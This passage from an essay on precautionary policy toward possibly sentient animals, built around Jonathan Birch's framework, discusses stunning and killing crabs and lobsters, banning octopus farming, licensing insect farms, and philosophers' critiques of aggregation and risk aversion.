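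Roth and Øines (2010), in *Stunning and killing of edible crabs (Cancer pagurus)*, reached a similar figure by a different method. They put crabs in seawater at 40°C and found that all responses had stopped after five minutes, when the crabs' average internal temperature was just over 26°C. They estimated that a crab would take about two and a half minutes to get that warm in boiling water. A later paper that Roth co-wrote, *Electrical stunning of edible crabs (Cancer pagurus)*, puts this time at up to two minutes.

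Neither experiment measured pain. Fregin and Bickmeyer also recorded some electrical signals from dead lobsters in hot water, so cooking itself may have produced part of the activity in the live ones. The figures also apply only to large animals. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Browning, Burn and colleagues, 2025) updates the 2021 report's work on commercial practices and cites evidence that small species may become hot enough to lose consciousness or die in under ten seconds. But nobody has shown that large crabs and lobsters die quickly or feel nothing, and crayfish appear to have nerve cells that detect harmful heat. A panel would have good reason to treat two and a half minutes of severe pain as a realistic possibility.

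### Whether stunning works

An electric stunner is supposed to make the animal unconscious before it can feel the boiling water or the knife. Roth and Øines found that a strong enough electric field made crabs insensible within one second. When the shock failed to stun them, the crabs shed all their limbs, so a badly adjusted stunner could cause great distress.

Fregin and Bickmeyer found that stunning set off activity resembling an epileptic seizure in lobsters, and sometimes in crayfish. The animals then went slack and did not respond to touch for 10 to 60 minutes. When the researchers put stunned crayfish in boiling water, the nervous system reacted much less than usual. In lobsters, stunning weakened or delayed the reaction during the first 20 seconds, but the researchers found no other difference between stunned and unstunned animals.

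Nobody knows what this state feels like to a lobster, if it feels like anything. Humans lose consciousness during a seizure that involves the whole brain, and the same may be true of crustaceans. But Bainbridge's case shows that a human can be unresponsive and still conscious. The 2021 team had only medium confidence that electrical stunning makes decapods unconscious, and no confidence in chilling, which many people use to make the animals easier to handle. Fregin and Bickmeyer still detected responses to touch in lobsters that had spent an hour in seawater ice.

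Some later findings are more encouraging. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, a review from 2025, describes a 2022 study in which Neil and colleagues recorded activity in central and peripheral nerves. The activity stopped when they stunned the animals, and a ten-second shock was enough to kill them. *Euthanasia Methods in Invertebrates*, published in January 2026, reports that stunning kills some crustaceans outright and effectively stops central nervous activity in others. It adds that operators must adjust the current to the animal's species, size, developmental stage and moult stage.

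These results justify somewhat more confidence than the 2021 team had, but they do not explain away the seizures and the lobsters' reaction to boiling. Fregin and Bickmeyer used the same brand of stunner as Neil and colleagues, the Crustastun, so the type of machine cannot fully account for their different results. The recordings also have drawbacks. According to *The efficacy of electrical stunning of New Zealand rock lobster (Jasus edwardsii)*, researchers usually have to open the shell and expose the nerves, which is likely to hurt an animal that has had no anaesthetic. They also record from particular nerve fibres, whereas that study tried to measure the animal's overall neural activity.

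### Why doubt can justify a second precaution

Given the uncertainty, Birch recommends stunning the animal, killing it quickly with a blade or spike, and only then boiling it. A crustacean's nervous system is spread through its body, so destroying the brain is not enough. A crab has two main nerve clusters, which a trained person can pierce in rapid succession (double spiking). A lobster has 13 in a line, so the person has to cut it lengthwise from head to tail. Either method can take up to ten seconds.

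An invented calculation shows what each step contributes. Suppose that an adult lobster suffers for 150 seconds in boiling water and for 10 seconds when cut in half, and that there is a 30% chance that stunning paralyses it without making it unconscious.

| Method | Suffering if stunning works | Suffering if it only paralyses | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling alone | 150 seconds | 150 seconds | 150 seconds |
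| Stunning, then boiling | None | 150 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Mechanical killing alone | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Stunning, then mechanical killing | None | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |

Stunning makes suffering less likely, and mechanical killing limits how long it can last if the stun fails. On these figures, stunning before boiling is better than mechanical killing alone only if the stun fails less than about 7% of the time. The calculation assumes that every second is equally bad, that the shock doesn't hurt and that the person with the knife is skilled. An unskilled person might miss some of the nerve clusters, which is another reason to stun the animal first.

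Birch's formal proposal is weaker than the procedure he recommends. It would ban slaughter methods that needlessly risk prolonging or intensifying an animal's suffering, such as boiling animals alive "without prior stunning". A cook who stunned a lobster and then boiled it would comply. The 2021 report also allowed boiling after effective stunning. If the case for a second precaution is sound, a law based on either text would omit the step that matters most when a stun fails.

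### Five options under the four tests

A panel could consider these options for crabs and lobsters, and could combine some of them:

| Option | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Leave the method to whoever kills the animal | Large animals may suffer for two and a half minutes |
| Guidance | Recommend better methods | People can ignore it |
| Compulsory stunning | Make it illegal to boil an animal without stunning it | The stun may only paralyse the animal |
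| Stunning and rapid mechanical killing | Limit the suffering if the stun fails | It needs skilled workers and is slow |
| Ban on sale for home killing | Keep live animals away from untrained people | It does nothing about restaurants and factories |

**Permissibility.** None of the options violates an absolute human right, and all of them could be ethical in some circumstances. The philosopher Peter Carruthers might reject every option except the first. He wrote in 2007 that it is not wrong to ignore invertebrates' suffering, called the opposite belief "a serious moral perversion", and suspected that most ordinary people would agree with him. Birch expects that any informed group of citizens anywhere would recognise some limits on how people treat animals. A panel's vote would be evidence about which of them is right about the public.

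**Adequacy.** Having no rule is adequate only if the panel accepts the present risk, which would be hard to defend when quicker killing methods exist. UK industry codes already recommend stunning followed by double spiking or full splitting. Yet Browning and colleagues report that most UK crab processors pierce only one nerve cluster, that chefs usually split only a lobster's head because customers want the animal whole, and that restaurants and home cooks still commonly boil animals alive. Experts could therefore be fairly confident that guidance alone leaves much of the risk in place.

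Whether compulsory stunning is adequate depends on how much doubt the panel will tolerate. A panel convinced by the 2022 results could decide that stunning was enough. The mechanical step would then fail the next test, because it would add a burden that was not needed for adequacy. Birch's case for two precautions depends on the judgment that stunning alone leaves too much risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

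Manufacturers sell small stunners that take one animal at a time for restaurants, and large machines for processors. To judge reasonable necessity, the panel would need prices for both and an estimate of the extra labour for spiking or splitting. Workers in English slaughterhouses need a certificate and three months of training. Birch thinks three months may be excessive for killing crabs and lobsters, but that a one-day course surely would not be.

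The greatest difficulty is scale. Browning and colleagues consider double spiking and full splitting unworkable in a large commercial operation, because both need highly trained people. A rule that required them everywhere could therefore close factories. The 2021 report accepted, as an alternative, a machine that stuns the animal and then keeps the current on until it dies, provided that its makers have designed and tested it to kill quickly. Such a machine might take longer than a knife to destroy the brain. When Roth and Øines tried a one-second shock followed by a weaker two-minute one, only 60% of the crabs died. The law could require that every animal be dead soon after the stun and before it is boiled, and let restaurants use a knife and factories use a machine that they can show works.

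A stunning rule would be hard to apply in home kitchens, because few people would buy a stunner to cook one lobster. Online retailers deliver live lobsters to homes without checking whether the buyer knows how to kill one. The 2021 team recommended ending sales to untrained people. This is a fairly mild restriction, because home cooks could take a course or buy a lobster that a fishmonger had already killed.

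**Consistency.** A ban on boiling could create a new risk if people can still take live animals home. Some would use the freezer instead, where a crab can take more than an hour to die and sheds its limbs. Browning and colleagues think this may be worse than boiling. Others might put the animal in cold water and heat it slowly, which Fregin and Bickmeyer consider acceptable because their lobsters and crayfish showed no distress. Other researchers saw crabs and crayfish try to escape or shed limbs during slow heating, so the 2021 team would allow it only after stunning. Restricting sales of live animals for home use would prevent both problems, so there is good reason to combine it with a stunning rule.

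The panel would also have to compare crabs with other animals. England already expects people who slaughter mammals and birds to be trained. Weaker evidence of sentience might justify a shorter course for people who kill crustaceans, but it would hardly justify no training. A rule for kitchens would not stop fishing crews from leaving most wild-caught shrimp to suffocate. Suffocation is very unlikely to be humane, but crews at sea have fewer practical alternatives than cooks do. That is a reason to develop better methods for boats, but it does little to justify letting restaurants continue to boil lobsters alive.

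### The law on killing crustaceans

Switzerland and New Zealand prohibit boiling decapods alive without stunning them first. Birch finds New Zealand's 2018 rule more encouraging because New Zealand has a shellfish industry and Switzerland does not. By April 2025, parts of Italy had also banned live boiling. Switzerland and parts of Italy had also banned chilling as a stunning method.

British law was less clear when Birch's book came out in 2024. The 2022 Act applies to government policy, not to cooks. While it was still a bill, *Octopus, crabs and lobsters feel pain*, an article in The Conversation by the team behind the 2021 report, noted that people could go on boiling lobsters and dismembering crabs as before. England's 2015 regulations on killing animals go further. They forbid causing an animal avoidable pain while killing it and require the person to have the knowledge and skill to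 kill humanely. The section containing these rules explicitly covers invertebrates. Birch therefore thinks that boiling a crab alive is arguably illegal already, but that the wording is too ambiguous for a prosecution to be likely. He wants Parliament to prohibit the practice explicitly.

Britain has regulated how the industry handles crabs before. The UK banned declawing, in which fishers twist off a crab's claws and may throw it back alive, from 1986 until an EU regulation overrode the ban in 2000. The 2021 team recommended restoring the ban. It had high confidence that declawing causes suffering, more than it had in any stunning method.

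### Why Birch would ban octopus farming

People can keep eating lobsters and change how they kill them. Birch doubts that any similar change would make octopus farming acceptable. Most octopuses live alone and attack others that come too close. Their soft skin tears easily when people handle them or when they shoot backwards into a wall to escape. Under stress, some eat their own arms. Aquariums keep them in separate tanks with shelter and things to explore, but a farm that did this for thousands of animals could not make a profit.

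Browning and colleagues add that keepers struggle to raise young octopuses. At best, 30% to 40% of common octopus hatchlings survive to day 40, and fewer than 10% to day 60. Many operations therefore catch young octopuses in the wild and fatten them in tanks. There is no established humane method for slaughtering octopuses at scale. The companies behind proposed farms in the Canary Islands suggested immersing them in ice slurry, but there is no evidence that this is humane, and critics say it causes prolonged distress in fish.

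The industry wants to farm octopuses mainly for commercial reasons, since demand is rising, and octopuses grow fast and sell at high prices. The common octopus copes with handling and transport better than some other species, which is some evidence in the farmers' favour, but it doesn't solve the problem of crowding. Birch denies that farming octopuses would help to feed the world sustainably, because they are predators and farmers have to feed them other sea animals. The suffering would probably be severe and last for much of the animal's life, and the reason for causing it is fairly weak.

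A strict reader of the reasonable necessity test could object that a ban goes further than necessary. A licence with a genuine welfare code would stop any octopus farm that could not meet it, but allow one that could. This is a strong objection to the 2021 report, which described high-welfare octopus farming as impossible. Birch's book says only that it is "very unlikely", which makes it harder to rule out a successful licence application in advance.

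A ban has two practical advantages over a licence. It settles the matter before anyone has invested, whereas a company that had already spent millions on a farm would press officials to write a code it could pass. It also does very little economic harm while there is no industry, because nobody loses a job. The licence is still the better choice if the panel trusts its regulator to refuse applications; otherwise, the ban is easier to justify.

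The 2021 team pointed out that a UK ban on octopus farming would not immediately benefit octopuses, since the country had no octopus farms, and suggested that the government also consider banning imports of farmed octopus. Some US states have since banned octopus farming and imports of farmed octopus. Neither measure protects wild octopuses, which fishing crews may club or leave to suffocate. A farm would add weeks or months of confinement before a death whose humaneness is just as doubtful, so a panel could ban farming without implying that present fishing methods are acceptable.

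### Why he would license insect farming

Insect farms raise crickets, mealworms and the larvae of black soldier flies. Supporters say insects can turn food waste into protein efficiently. The EU has been approving new insect foods for people since 2021, but Birch suspects much of the industry's growth will come from feed for farmed chickens and fish. Jeff Sebo and Jason Schukraft, two critics of the industry, expected it to grow fiftyfold in a decade.

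Insect farms use many slaughter methods, including boiling, freezing, drying, crushing and shredding, and no standard code governs the choice. One company described killing insects with steam as humane but cited no evidence. A report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recommended freezing or shredding. Birch objects that slow freezing may be as bad for an insect as for a crab. He thinks shredding may be the best method available for now, because it at least destroys the brain quickly.

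He does not want to ban insect farms. Anyone who accepts farming pigs and chickens under welfare rules would need a reason to refuse insect farming under equivalent rules. People know enough about what octopuses need to doubt that a farm could provide it. They mostly don't know what insects need, and the possible environmental benefit of farming insects gives them a stronger reason to find out. That benefit is smaller if the insects mainly become cheap feed for intensive chicken farms, so a panel should ask where the protein would go.

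Birch's licence would apply to companies that farm sentience candidates or investigation priorities for which there are no welfare rules. It would work like this:

1. A company that wants to sell its products submits a code of good practice and agrees to inspections.
2. If the industry already has a recognised code for that species, the company promises to follow it.
3. If there is no such code, the company pays for one. The licensing authority, such as the UK's environment department, chooses independent experts to write it.
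4. The company gives the experts full access to its farm, and they can require changes.
5. The authority publishes the code, leaving out commercially sensitive details if the company asks.

The idea comes from medicine, where a drug company pays for the trials that show its product is safe. A trial of the final product would not show how a cricket lived, so the experts have to examine the whole process and inspectors have to keep checking it. Birch insists on independence because he has heard people in the shellfish industry defend harmful practices by saying there is no "proof" that they cause suffering. He also mentions a British shrimp farm that promised "high welfare standards" on its website but did not say where it had published them or who checked them.

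The licensing proposal does not entirely fit Birch's own categories, because farmers kill two of the three most commonly farmed insects as larvae, and he classes these larvae only as investigation priorities. Scientists know too little about them for experts to write a detailed code yet, so for these farms the licence would at first mainly be a way to make companies pay for research. Birch and the biologist Lars Chittka have begun a project on the welfare needs of crickets and black soldier fly larvae.

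### Cost and relocation

Companies could object that the experts might demand changes they can't afford. Birch's example is eyestalk ablation, in which shrimp breeders cut off one or both of a female's eyestalks to make her produce eggs sooner. Suppose experts order a breeder to stop. The breeder says this would ruin the business, the experts point to others who manage without ablation, and the breeder answers that there are too few of them to show that stopping is financially safe.

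The evidence here supports the experts. Browning and colleagues cite trials in which females that kept their eyestalks reproduced better and had hardier offspring. Breeders may therefore overestimate the cost of a change they haven't tried. That won't always be true, and a panel would need independent cost figures for each demand because companies have an interest in exaggerating.

A licence would also be expensive for a small start-up, since Birch expects a new code to cost tens of thousands of pounds. Under his scheme, the first company in a field would pay for a code that its competitors could then follow for free. The authority could spread the cost without weakening the code by charging later applicants a share and using the money to refund the first company.

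Critics also say that strict licensing would stifle innovation and drive companies to countries with lower standards. Birch replies that governments should encourage the kinds of innovation that don't put animals at serious risk. If licensing discourages the other kinds, he doesn't see that as a reason to abandon it. He would have a citizens' panel help design the scheme, where these trade-offs arise, but not decide each application.

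His reply is stronger on innovation than on relocation. If a cricket farm moves abroad and treats its animals worse there, the licence has reduced jobs at home and increased suffering. Critics raised the same objection about imported meat against Belgium's stunning rules. But Birch makes the licence a condition of sale, so a government could require it of foreign farms that export to its market. Some US states have taken the blunter step of banning imports of farmed octopus. Inspectors would have to visit the foreign farms, or the code would bind only the companies that had stayed.

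## Whether the verdict is too weak or too strong

Under Birch's licence, companies may raise and kill insects for food if they follow a good code. Critics who think animals have a right not to be killed find this far too weak. Others worry that his principles could demand far too much, because insects are so numerous that even a small chance of sentience might give them a larger claim than humans on everyone's time and money.

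### A low floor

Birch wants a duty that utilitarians, Kantians, religious believers and defenders of animal rights can all accept. The legal scholar John Adenitire praises the book's rigour and its effect on British law, but argues in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026) that looking for overlap between such different outlooks may produce only minimal protection for animals. He adds that Birch risks lowering the standard further by including serious academic views on which animals have no moral status.

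The structure of Birch's principles supports this complaint. Each view he admits to the zone of reasonable disagreement can only shorten the list of protections that everyone in the zone accepts. It can only lengthen the list of defensible activities, because an activity is defensible if even one reasonable view gives a strong reason for it. If one such view gives a strong reason for intensive farming, the remaining question is which precautions farmers should take. Birch's duty also concerns only suffering, so a farmer who painlessly killed a well-kept pig would not breach it, whereas a right to life would forbid the killing.

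Adenitire thinks a rights-based approach would protect animals more robustly, but he concedes that governments are less likely to adopt it. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane is less willing to compromise for practicality. In *In defence of sentient rights* (2026), a reply to another scholar's proposal for animal rights, he argues that putting pragmatism before moral relevance when awarding legal rights is a mistake and may stall progress for animals.

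Birch personally believes that sentience is of fundamental moral importance, a view called sentientism, but he tries to stay neutral between reasonable moral outlooks. The philosopher David DeGrazia is an ally of Birch but uses a different strategy. In *From the edge to the grounds of "sentientism"*, DeGrazia (2026) points to his own recent book, in which he argues outright for sentientism. If that argument succeeds, the views that deny animals moral status are mistaken, and the standard need not be lowered to suit them. But people who remain unconvinced would live under a law whose justification they reject, which Birch hopes to avoid.

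The journal's list of 21 commentaries on Birch's précis includes no reply from him, but his book suggests one. The duty in his first principle is a minimum. A believer in animal rights can accept it and campaign for more, and a panel can recommend more, as the Danish panel did. Many farms would fail to meet even the minimum, because a farmer who withholds affordable pain relief is causing gratuitous suffering.

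This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the standard leaves farming untouched. It doesn't remove the political risk, because a government that adopts a minimum may treat it as all it has to do, and an industry that meets it can cite the official approval against campaigners. Moral argument can't settle whether modest rules lead to stronger ones or hinder them, because that depends on politics. Adenitire's concession also counts in Birch's favour, since a stronger standard wouldn't protect any animals if no government adopted it.

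*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, the review by Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, identifies a different gap in Birch's consensus, which is built around suffering and leaves out other things that reasonable people value, such as autonomy, cultural traditions and religious commandments. The reviewers suggest extending the duty so that people also avoid gratuitously violating the principles of any reasonable ethical view. This would give more influence to animal rights, but also to a religious duty to slaughter without stunning. Both sides of the Belgian case could then have appealed to the extended duty, and the judges would still have had to weigh their claims against each other.

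### Rights for insects

Birch's own view is closer to Adenitire's than his policy framework suggests. In a later article, *Ethics for a large sentient world*, Birch (2026) holds that sentience brings at least minimal rights, including a right not to be harmed without adequate justification. But because of insects, he denies that every sentient being can have robust rights, meaning rights that human interests do not easily override.

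Insect farms kill over a trillion insects a year, and growing crops kills even more. People also kill mosquitoes to prevent malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them children under five. In 2022, researchers announced an insecticide treatment that cramps mosquitoes' wing muscles, so they can't fly and they starve to death. If each mosquito had a robust right not to be harmed, people would have to give up insecticide-treated nets. They could distribute malaria vaccines instead, but more children would die than if they used both nets and vaccines.

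Birch rejects the reply that insects lose their protection because they threaten human life, since hardly any individual insect does. He compares them to a herd of elephants trampling a farmer's field. Each elephant poses a negligible threat to the food supply, however many others there are, and no defender of animal rights would let the farmer shoot them all. Someone who kills individuals because of the total threat from their species is not treating them as holders of robust rights.

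The philosopher Angie Pepper thinks this misunderstands rights. She points out in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (2026) that even human rights conflict, as when a doctor with a hundred patients can treat only some of them. People have a fundamental interest in avoiding malaria, so they may sometimes infringe an insect's right in order to protect themselves, perhaps because death is a greater harm to a more complex being. They may not kill an insect merely because they dislike its buzzing. Even a justified infringement wrongs the insect, so people have a duty to look for alternatives.

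In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, Birch (2026) replies that Pepper's conflict exists only when people add up many minor risks. He compares killing insects to killing a whole population of dogs because together they pose an unacceptable risk of rabies, a policy that does not grant each dog a robust right to life.

Birch is right that Pepper needs to explain why small threats from separate insects can be added together to justify killing each one. Without that explanation, rights for insects would either forbid the nets or be overridden so easily that they would offer little more than Birch's own minimum. The problem mostly disappears for pigs and hens, which people kill for food they could often replace. For those animals, Adenitire's case for a stronger standard is unaffected.

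### When insects outnumber people

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong approach the problem from the opposite direction, by combining two claims that are each fairly plausible. The first is that the moral concern people owe a being is proportional to its capacity for good and bad experiences, and the second is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so their combined capacity would equal that of 10 trillion humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. Looking after insects might then be humanity's highest priority.

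One of the two philosophers is tempted to accept that humans do not deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather revise any principle that leads to that conclusion. They agree that Birch's principles come close to the conclusion and that he stops short of drawing it.

Birch does so largely by giving the decision to panels of humans, who would never vote to demolish London for the sake of its insects. The reviewers ask what justifies the human majority. Suppose each species received seats in proportion to its numbers, its probability of being sentient and its degree of sentience. If there were a 10% chance that insects had a millionth of human sentience, they would receive about a hundred seats for every human one, which would leave humans with one or two seats on Birch's panel of 150.

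The reviewers also imagine a visitor from space who knows human science and ethics and has been told to err on the side of protecting beings that might be sentient. They doubt that this visitor would put humans first. They also imagine a philosopher, Birch₁, who accepts all of Birch's principles and would not put humans first either. Birch₁ expects human panels to violate those principles and recommends something far more radical. The reviewers think Birch₁ might have a better argument than Birch.

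However, the argument depends heavily on adding up experiences, which many reasonable people reject. On the view that no number of small burdens can outweigh a very large one, 10¹⁹ faint discomforts would not outweigh the destruction of a city. This defence fails if each insect can suffer intensely. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also acknowledge that Birch, whose principles forbid causing suffering, might distinguish causing it from failing to prevent it. People would then have no duty to rescue insects from drought or predators, though they would still have to justify using insecticides.

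A more popular defence is that humans matter more because their minds are more sophisticated. The reviewers warn that this argument could also imply that future AI systems or biologically engineered beings matter more than humans, because they might surpass humans in the same respects. It would be suspiciously convenient if only one threshold mattered and humans were just above it.

### Sebo's use of probabilities

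The same review discusses *The Moral Circle* (2025) by the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who gives probability a more direct role than Birch does. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, Sebo stays neutral between two rules. On the "expected weight view", people multiply the probability of a harm by its size. On the "precautionary view", they treat a harm that might occur as if it will occur.

Suppose a decision would harm 1,000 insects that have a 2% chance of being sentient. Under the expected weight view they count as 20 animals that certainly suffer, and under the precautionary view they count as 1,000. Birch leaves the weighing to a panel once the insects qualify as sentience candidates, and doesn't assign them a number himself.

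Sebo's chapter titles, such as "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do", fit the precautionary view. The reviewers doubt that he means them literally. A one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming it will happen. Some possible harms also exclude each other, so nobody could consistently assume them all. For example, an animal can't both die now and feel pain later.

Multiplying has radical results of its own. Sebo regards each of these ideas as having a real chance of being true:

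- Insects, future AI systems and perhaps microbes matter morally for their own sake.
- All beings that matter have an equal stake in life, so the best possible ant life counts as much as the best possible elephant life.
- Lives add up, so ten are worth more than one.
- Equal interests count equally, whatever the being's species or material and wherever or whenever it lives.

Someone who accepted all four ideas would apparently have to steer a runaway trolley away from two ants and into a human stranger. The reviewers rightly note that the ideas can each be plausible even if their combination is not. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, there would be about a 6% chance that all four were. But someone who multiplied each ant's weight by that figure would still count a colony of ten million ants as more than 600,000 human lives.

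Sebo accepts some of this in principle. In a 2023 article he defended what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that if ants would experience more pleasure in total than humans, people forced to choose should prefer the ants, other things being equal. He also discussed "Pascal's bugging", a case in which microbes are very unlikely to be sentient but so numerous that they might take priority over everyone else.

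He then gives practical reasons for restraint. Most insects die young, so their lives may contain more bad than good. People have special ties to those near them and know better how to help them. Humans also need to look after themselves to keep helping others. Sebo therefore recommends policies that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. But he thinks that if humans could one day sustainably devote most of their resources to nonhumans, they might have a duty to do so.

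Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that he is softening his message. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh those of humans, it is not enough to ask people to make "at least some sacrifices" while they meet their own needs.

Birch's threshold has the advantage of excluding microbes, however numerous they are, because they are not sentience candidates. Its drawback is an abrupt change at the boundary, which falls between a fly larva and the adult. Someone who multiplied the number of animals by their probability of sentience would treat larvae and adults similarly if their probabilities were close. The threshold also doesn't limit the argument from numbers for adult insects, where that argument is strongest, because they are already above the threshold.

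### Dust mites and the choice to do nothing

Birch protects against excessive demands most clearly by allowing people to consider a risk and decide to do nothing, as he thinks they reasonably might for dust mites. A large number of candidates would not by itself oblige anyone to make a large sacrifice.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that people can easily consider a question and then reject the obvious answer for bad reasons. They therefore read Birch as requiring people to consider the question responsibly and act on what they conclude. On this reading, a panel would need a good reason to do nothing for dust mites.

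The panel might say that nobody knows how to help the mites. That would be a good reason, but the mites would then probably not be candidates, because Birch's definition requires enough evidence to design precautions. It could instead say that the available measures are too burdensome for the good they would do. For example, people could stop washing their sheets at temperatures that kill mites, but this would be bad for anyone allergic to them. Someone who adds up suffering will answer that, with enough mites, the allergies are the smaller harm.

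The example therefore shows that Birch's principles do not force people to accept radical conclusions, but it does not show that doing nothing would be right. Birch could reply that he is offering a procedure for people who disagree about such questions. That explains why a panel's decision should become public policy. But Birch₁ can accept the panel's authority and still think it decided wrongly, as Birch himself would after a vote to permit the torture of octopuses. His reply does not address the argument about the central moral question.

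Birch sets a higher standard in his reply to Pepper and other critics. He argues that people who promise to reduce harm "as far as possible", or who dismiss a proposal as impractical, are relying on some other commitment that they think outweighs the harm, and that they should say what it is. One of his examples is Skanda Vale, a community in Wales that has practised a form of nonviolence since 1973. Even its members have to justify some harms, because they routinely give their animals worming drugs that are highly toxic to dung beetles. A panel that did nothing for dust mites would need to give the same kind of explanation.

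Birch has explored one possible explanation, drawn from essays Mahatma Gandhi wrote in 1926. On this view, a duty to care for someone can override the duty not to harm, provided the carer is sincerely committed to nonviolence and does as little harm as possible. As Birch interprets it, the number of animals then makes no difference, so a parent could wash a child's sheets however many mites died. This would block the argument from numbers, because nobody would add the mites' suffering together.

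Pepper objects that the same reasoning would let a parent kill a million children to save her own. Birch answers that a person committed to nonviolence must look for a peaceful solution first, and that people in conflict with other humans almost never run out of peaceful options. He largely accepts Gary O'Brien's criticism that duties of care don't realistically extend beyond particular personal and professional relationships. The view may therefore excuse the parent, but it gives much less of an excuse to a pesticide manufacturer selling to strangers. Birch concludes that Gandhi's framework is incompatible with modern industrial economies, so someone who adopted it to avoid one radical conclusion would soon have to accept another. He defends the framework without fully endorsing it, and it is not part of his policy proposals.

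### Several meanings of "cautious"

Some of the disagreement about insects comes from ambiguity in the word "cautious". Żuradzki wants Birch to separate different forms of risk aversion, which can lead to opposite choices.

In an invented example, a charity can prevent an hour of suffering for either 10 hens or 1,000 insects. The hour would be equally bad for each animal that can feel it. The hens are certainly sentient, and there is a 2% chance that the insects are. The insects all belong to one species, so either all of them can suffer or none can.

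| The charity helps | Still suffering if the insects are sentient | Still suffering if they are not | Expected number still suffering | Chance that the help achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hens | 1,000 insects | None | 20 | 0% |
| 1,000 insects | 10 hens | 10 hens | 10 | 98% |

Helping the insects has the higher expected value, because it relieves an average of 20 animals instead of 10. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcome, in which 1,000 animals suffer, will also choose the insects, but someone more concerned about wasting effort will choose the hens. Both could claim to be acting cautiously.

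Whether a risk-averse charity should help the hens or the insects depends on whether it cares more about its own effect or about the state of the world. One way to model risk aversion is to reduce the weight of the better outcome, for instance by squaring its probability. If the charity applies this to the good it does, the 2% chance of helping 1,000 insects shrinks to 0.04%, so helping the insects scores 0.4, against 10 for the hens. If it applies the same formula to the suffering left in the world, the 98% chance that helping the hens leaves no suffering shrinks to about 96%. The remaining 4% goes to the outcome in which 1,000 insects suffer, so helping the hens leaves a weighted total of about 40 animals suffering, compared with 10 if the charity helps the insects.

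Rethink Priorities finds the same division among wild animals. Aversion to bad outcomes favours the most abundant animals, while aversion to making no difference favours those most likely to be sentient. It also describes ambiguity aversion, which gives special weight to reducing ignorance and choosing actions with predictable results. Suppose nobody trusts the 2% figure and the true probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Helping the insects would then relieve between 1 and 100 animals on average. A person who dislikes such uncertainty might help the hens or pay for research on the insects.

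Someone who fears wasting effort might also spread the money across several species. If five insect species each had an independent 2% chance of being sentient, the chance of helping at least one sentient species would be nearly 10%. But the chances are probably not independent. Insects have similar brains, so evidence of sentience in one species would make sentience more likely in the others.

Knutsson and Munthe treat maximizing expected value as one variant of precautionary reasoning, whereas Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reserve the term for rules that sometimes accept a lower expected value to avoid the worst outcomes. The PARC tests don't specify which attitude to risk a panel should take. Birch can reasonably leave this to the members, because it is partly a matter of values. But members need to hear how these attitudes differ before they vote. Otherwise they might fear the worst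 outcome when discussing crabs and wasted effort when discussing insects, without noticing that they had changed their standard.

### Which mistake is worse

Żuradzki also wants a domain-specific reason for treating overlooked sentience as the worse mistake. Birch writes that the harms of needless protection are "often" less serious, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that these harms could often be more serious too. They argue that to establish a general tendency, Birch would need to know how frequent and how severe each kind of mistake is, which depends on the science in dispute.

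They illustrate this with a runaway trolley that will either kill a neighbour or destroy a colony of ten million ants. Even if ants are sentient, it isn't obvious which choice is the cautious one. Kate Bainbridge's case doesn't settle the general question either. A modest chance that she was conscious, multiplied by how badly she would suffer if she was, easily outweighed the downsides of sedating her. Her doctors could have reached the right decision without a special rule that failing to recognise sentience is worse than wrongly assuming it.

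Concern for liberty is another reason to look at each case separately. John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and he worried that people would stretch the idea of harm to cover speculative injuries. The reviewers derive a rival form of caution from this, in which people remain free to act until there is enough reason to believe they are harming a sentient being. Someone who mainly fears hurting fish would restrict fishing on suggestive evidence of pain, while someone who mainly fears wronging the people who catch and eat them would wait for stronger evidence. The reviewers see no reason to always prefer one kind of caution over the other.

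Comparing the two mistakes in particular cases shows how much the answer can vary:

| Decision | If people wrongly deny sentience | If people wrongly assume it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining treatment to an unresponsive patient | A conscious person is left terrified and in pain | Staff lose a few minutes |
| Stunning crabs | Crabs may suffer for minutes in boiling water | Processors and customers pay more |
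| Restricting research on neural organoids | Researchers may create suffering without noticing it | Patients may wait longer for treatments |
| Giving up insecticide-treated nets | Mosquitoes may die slowly and painfully | More children die of malaria |

Birch's priority is easy to justify for the patient, and fairly easy for crabs if stunning is cheap. It is much harder to justify for organoids. It looks wrong for the nets, and Birch himself says that giving them up would increase child mortality.

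Whether a precaution is proportionate depends as much on the precaution as on the animal. If a different insecticide protected children equally well at a similar price but killed mosquitoes faster, switching to it would do little harm even if mosquitoes were not sentient. Birch's priority would then support changing the insecticide, even though it could not justify giving up the nets.

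## Changing precautions as evidence and technology change

Whether a precaution is proportionate depends on what people know, what alternatives they have and what those alternatives cost, all of which change. An insecticide that killed mosquitoes faster and protected people equally well would make the present ones hard to defend, even if nobody had learned anything new about mosquitoes. Under Birch's third principle, decision-makers must revisit their decisions periodically and whenever significant new evidence emerges. The principle doesn't specify how often to do this or how much evidence is significant.

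### Reasons to tighten or loosen

New information can point in either direction:

| What people learn about | Reason to tighten | Reason to loosen |
|---|---|---|
| The being | It shows a sign of sentience that nobody had looked for | A supposed sign of sentience also occurs without awareness |
| The precaution | It works less well than people thought | It causes harm of its own, or a milder one works as well |
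| The cost | A better safeguard becomes cheap | The safeguard costs far more than expected |
| The activity | Another method can achieve the same aim | The activity saves more lives than expected |

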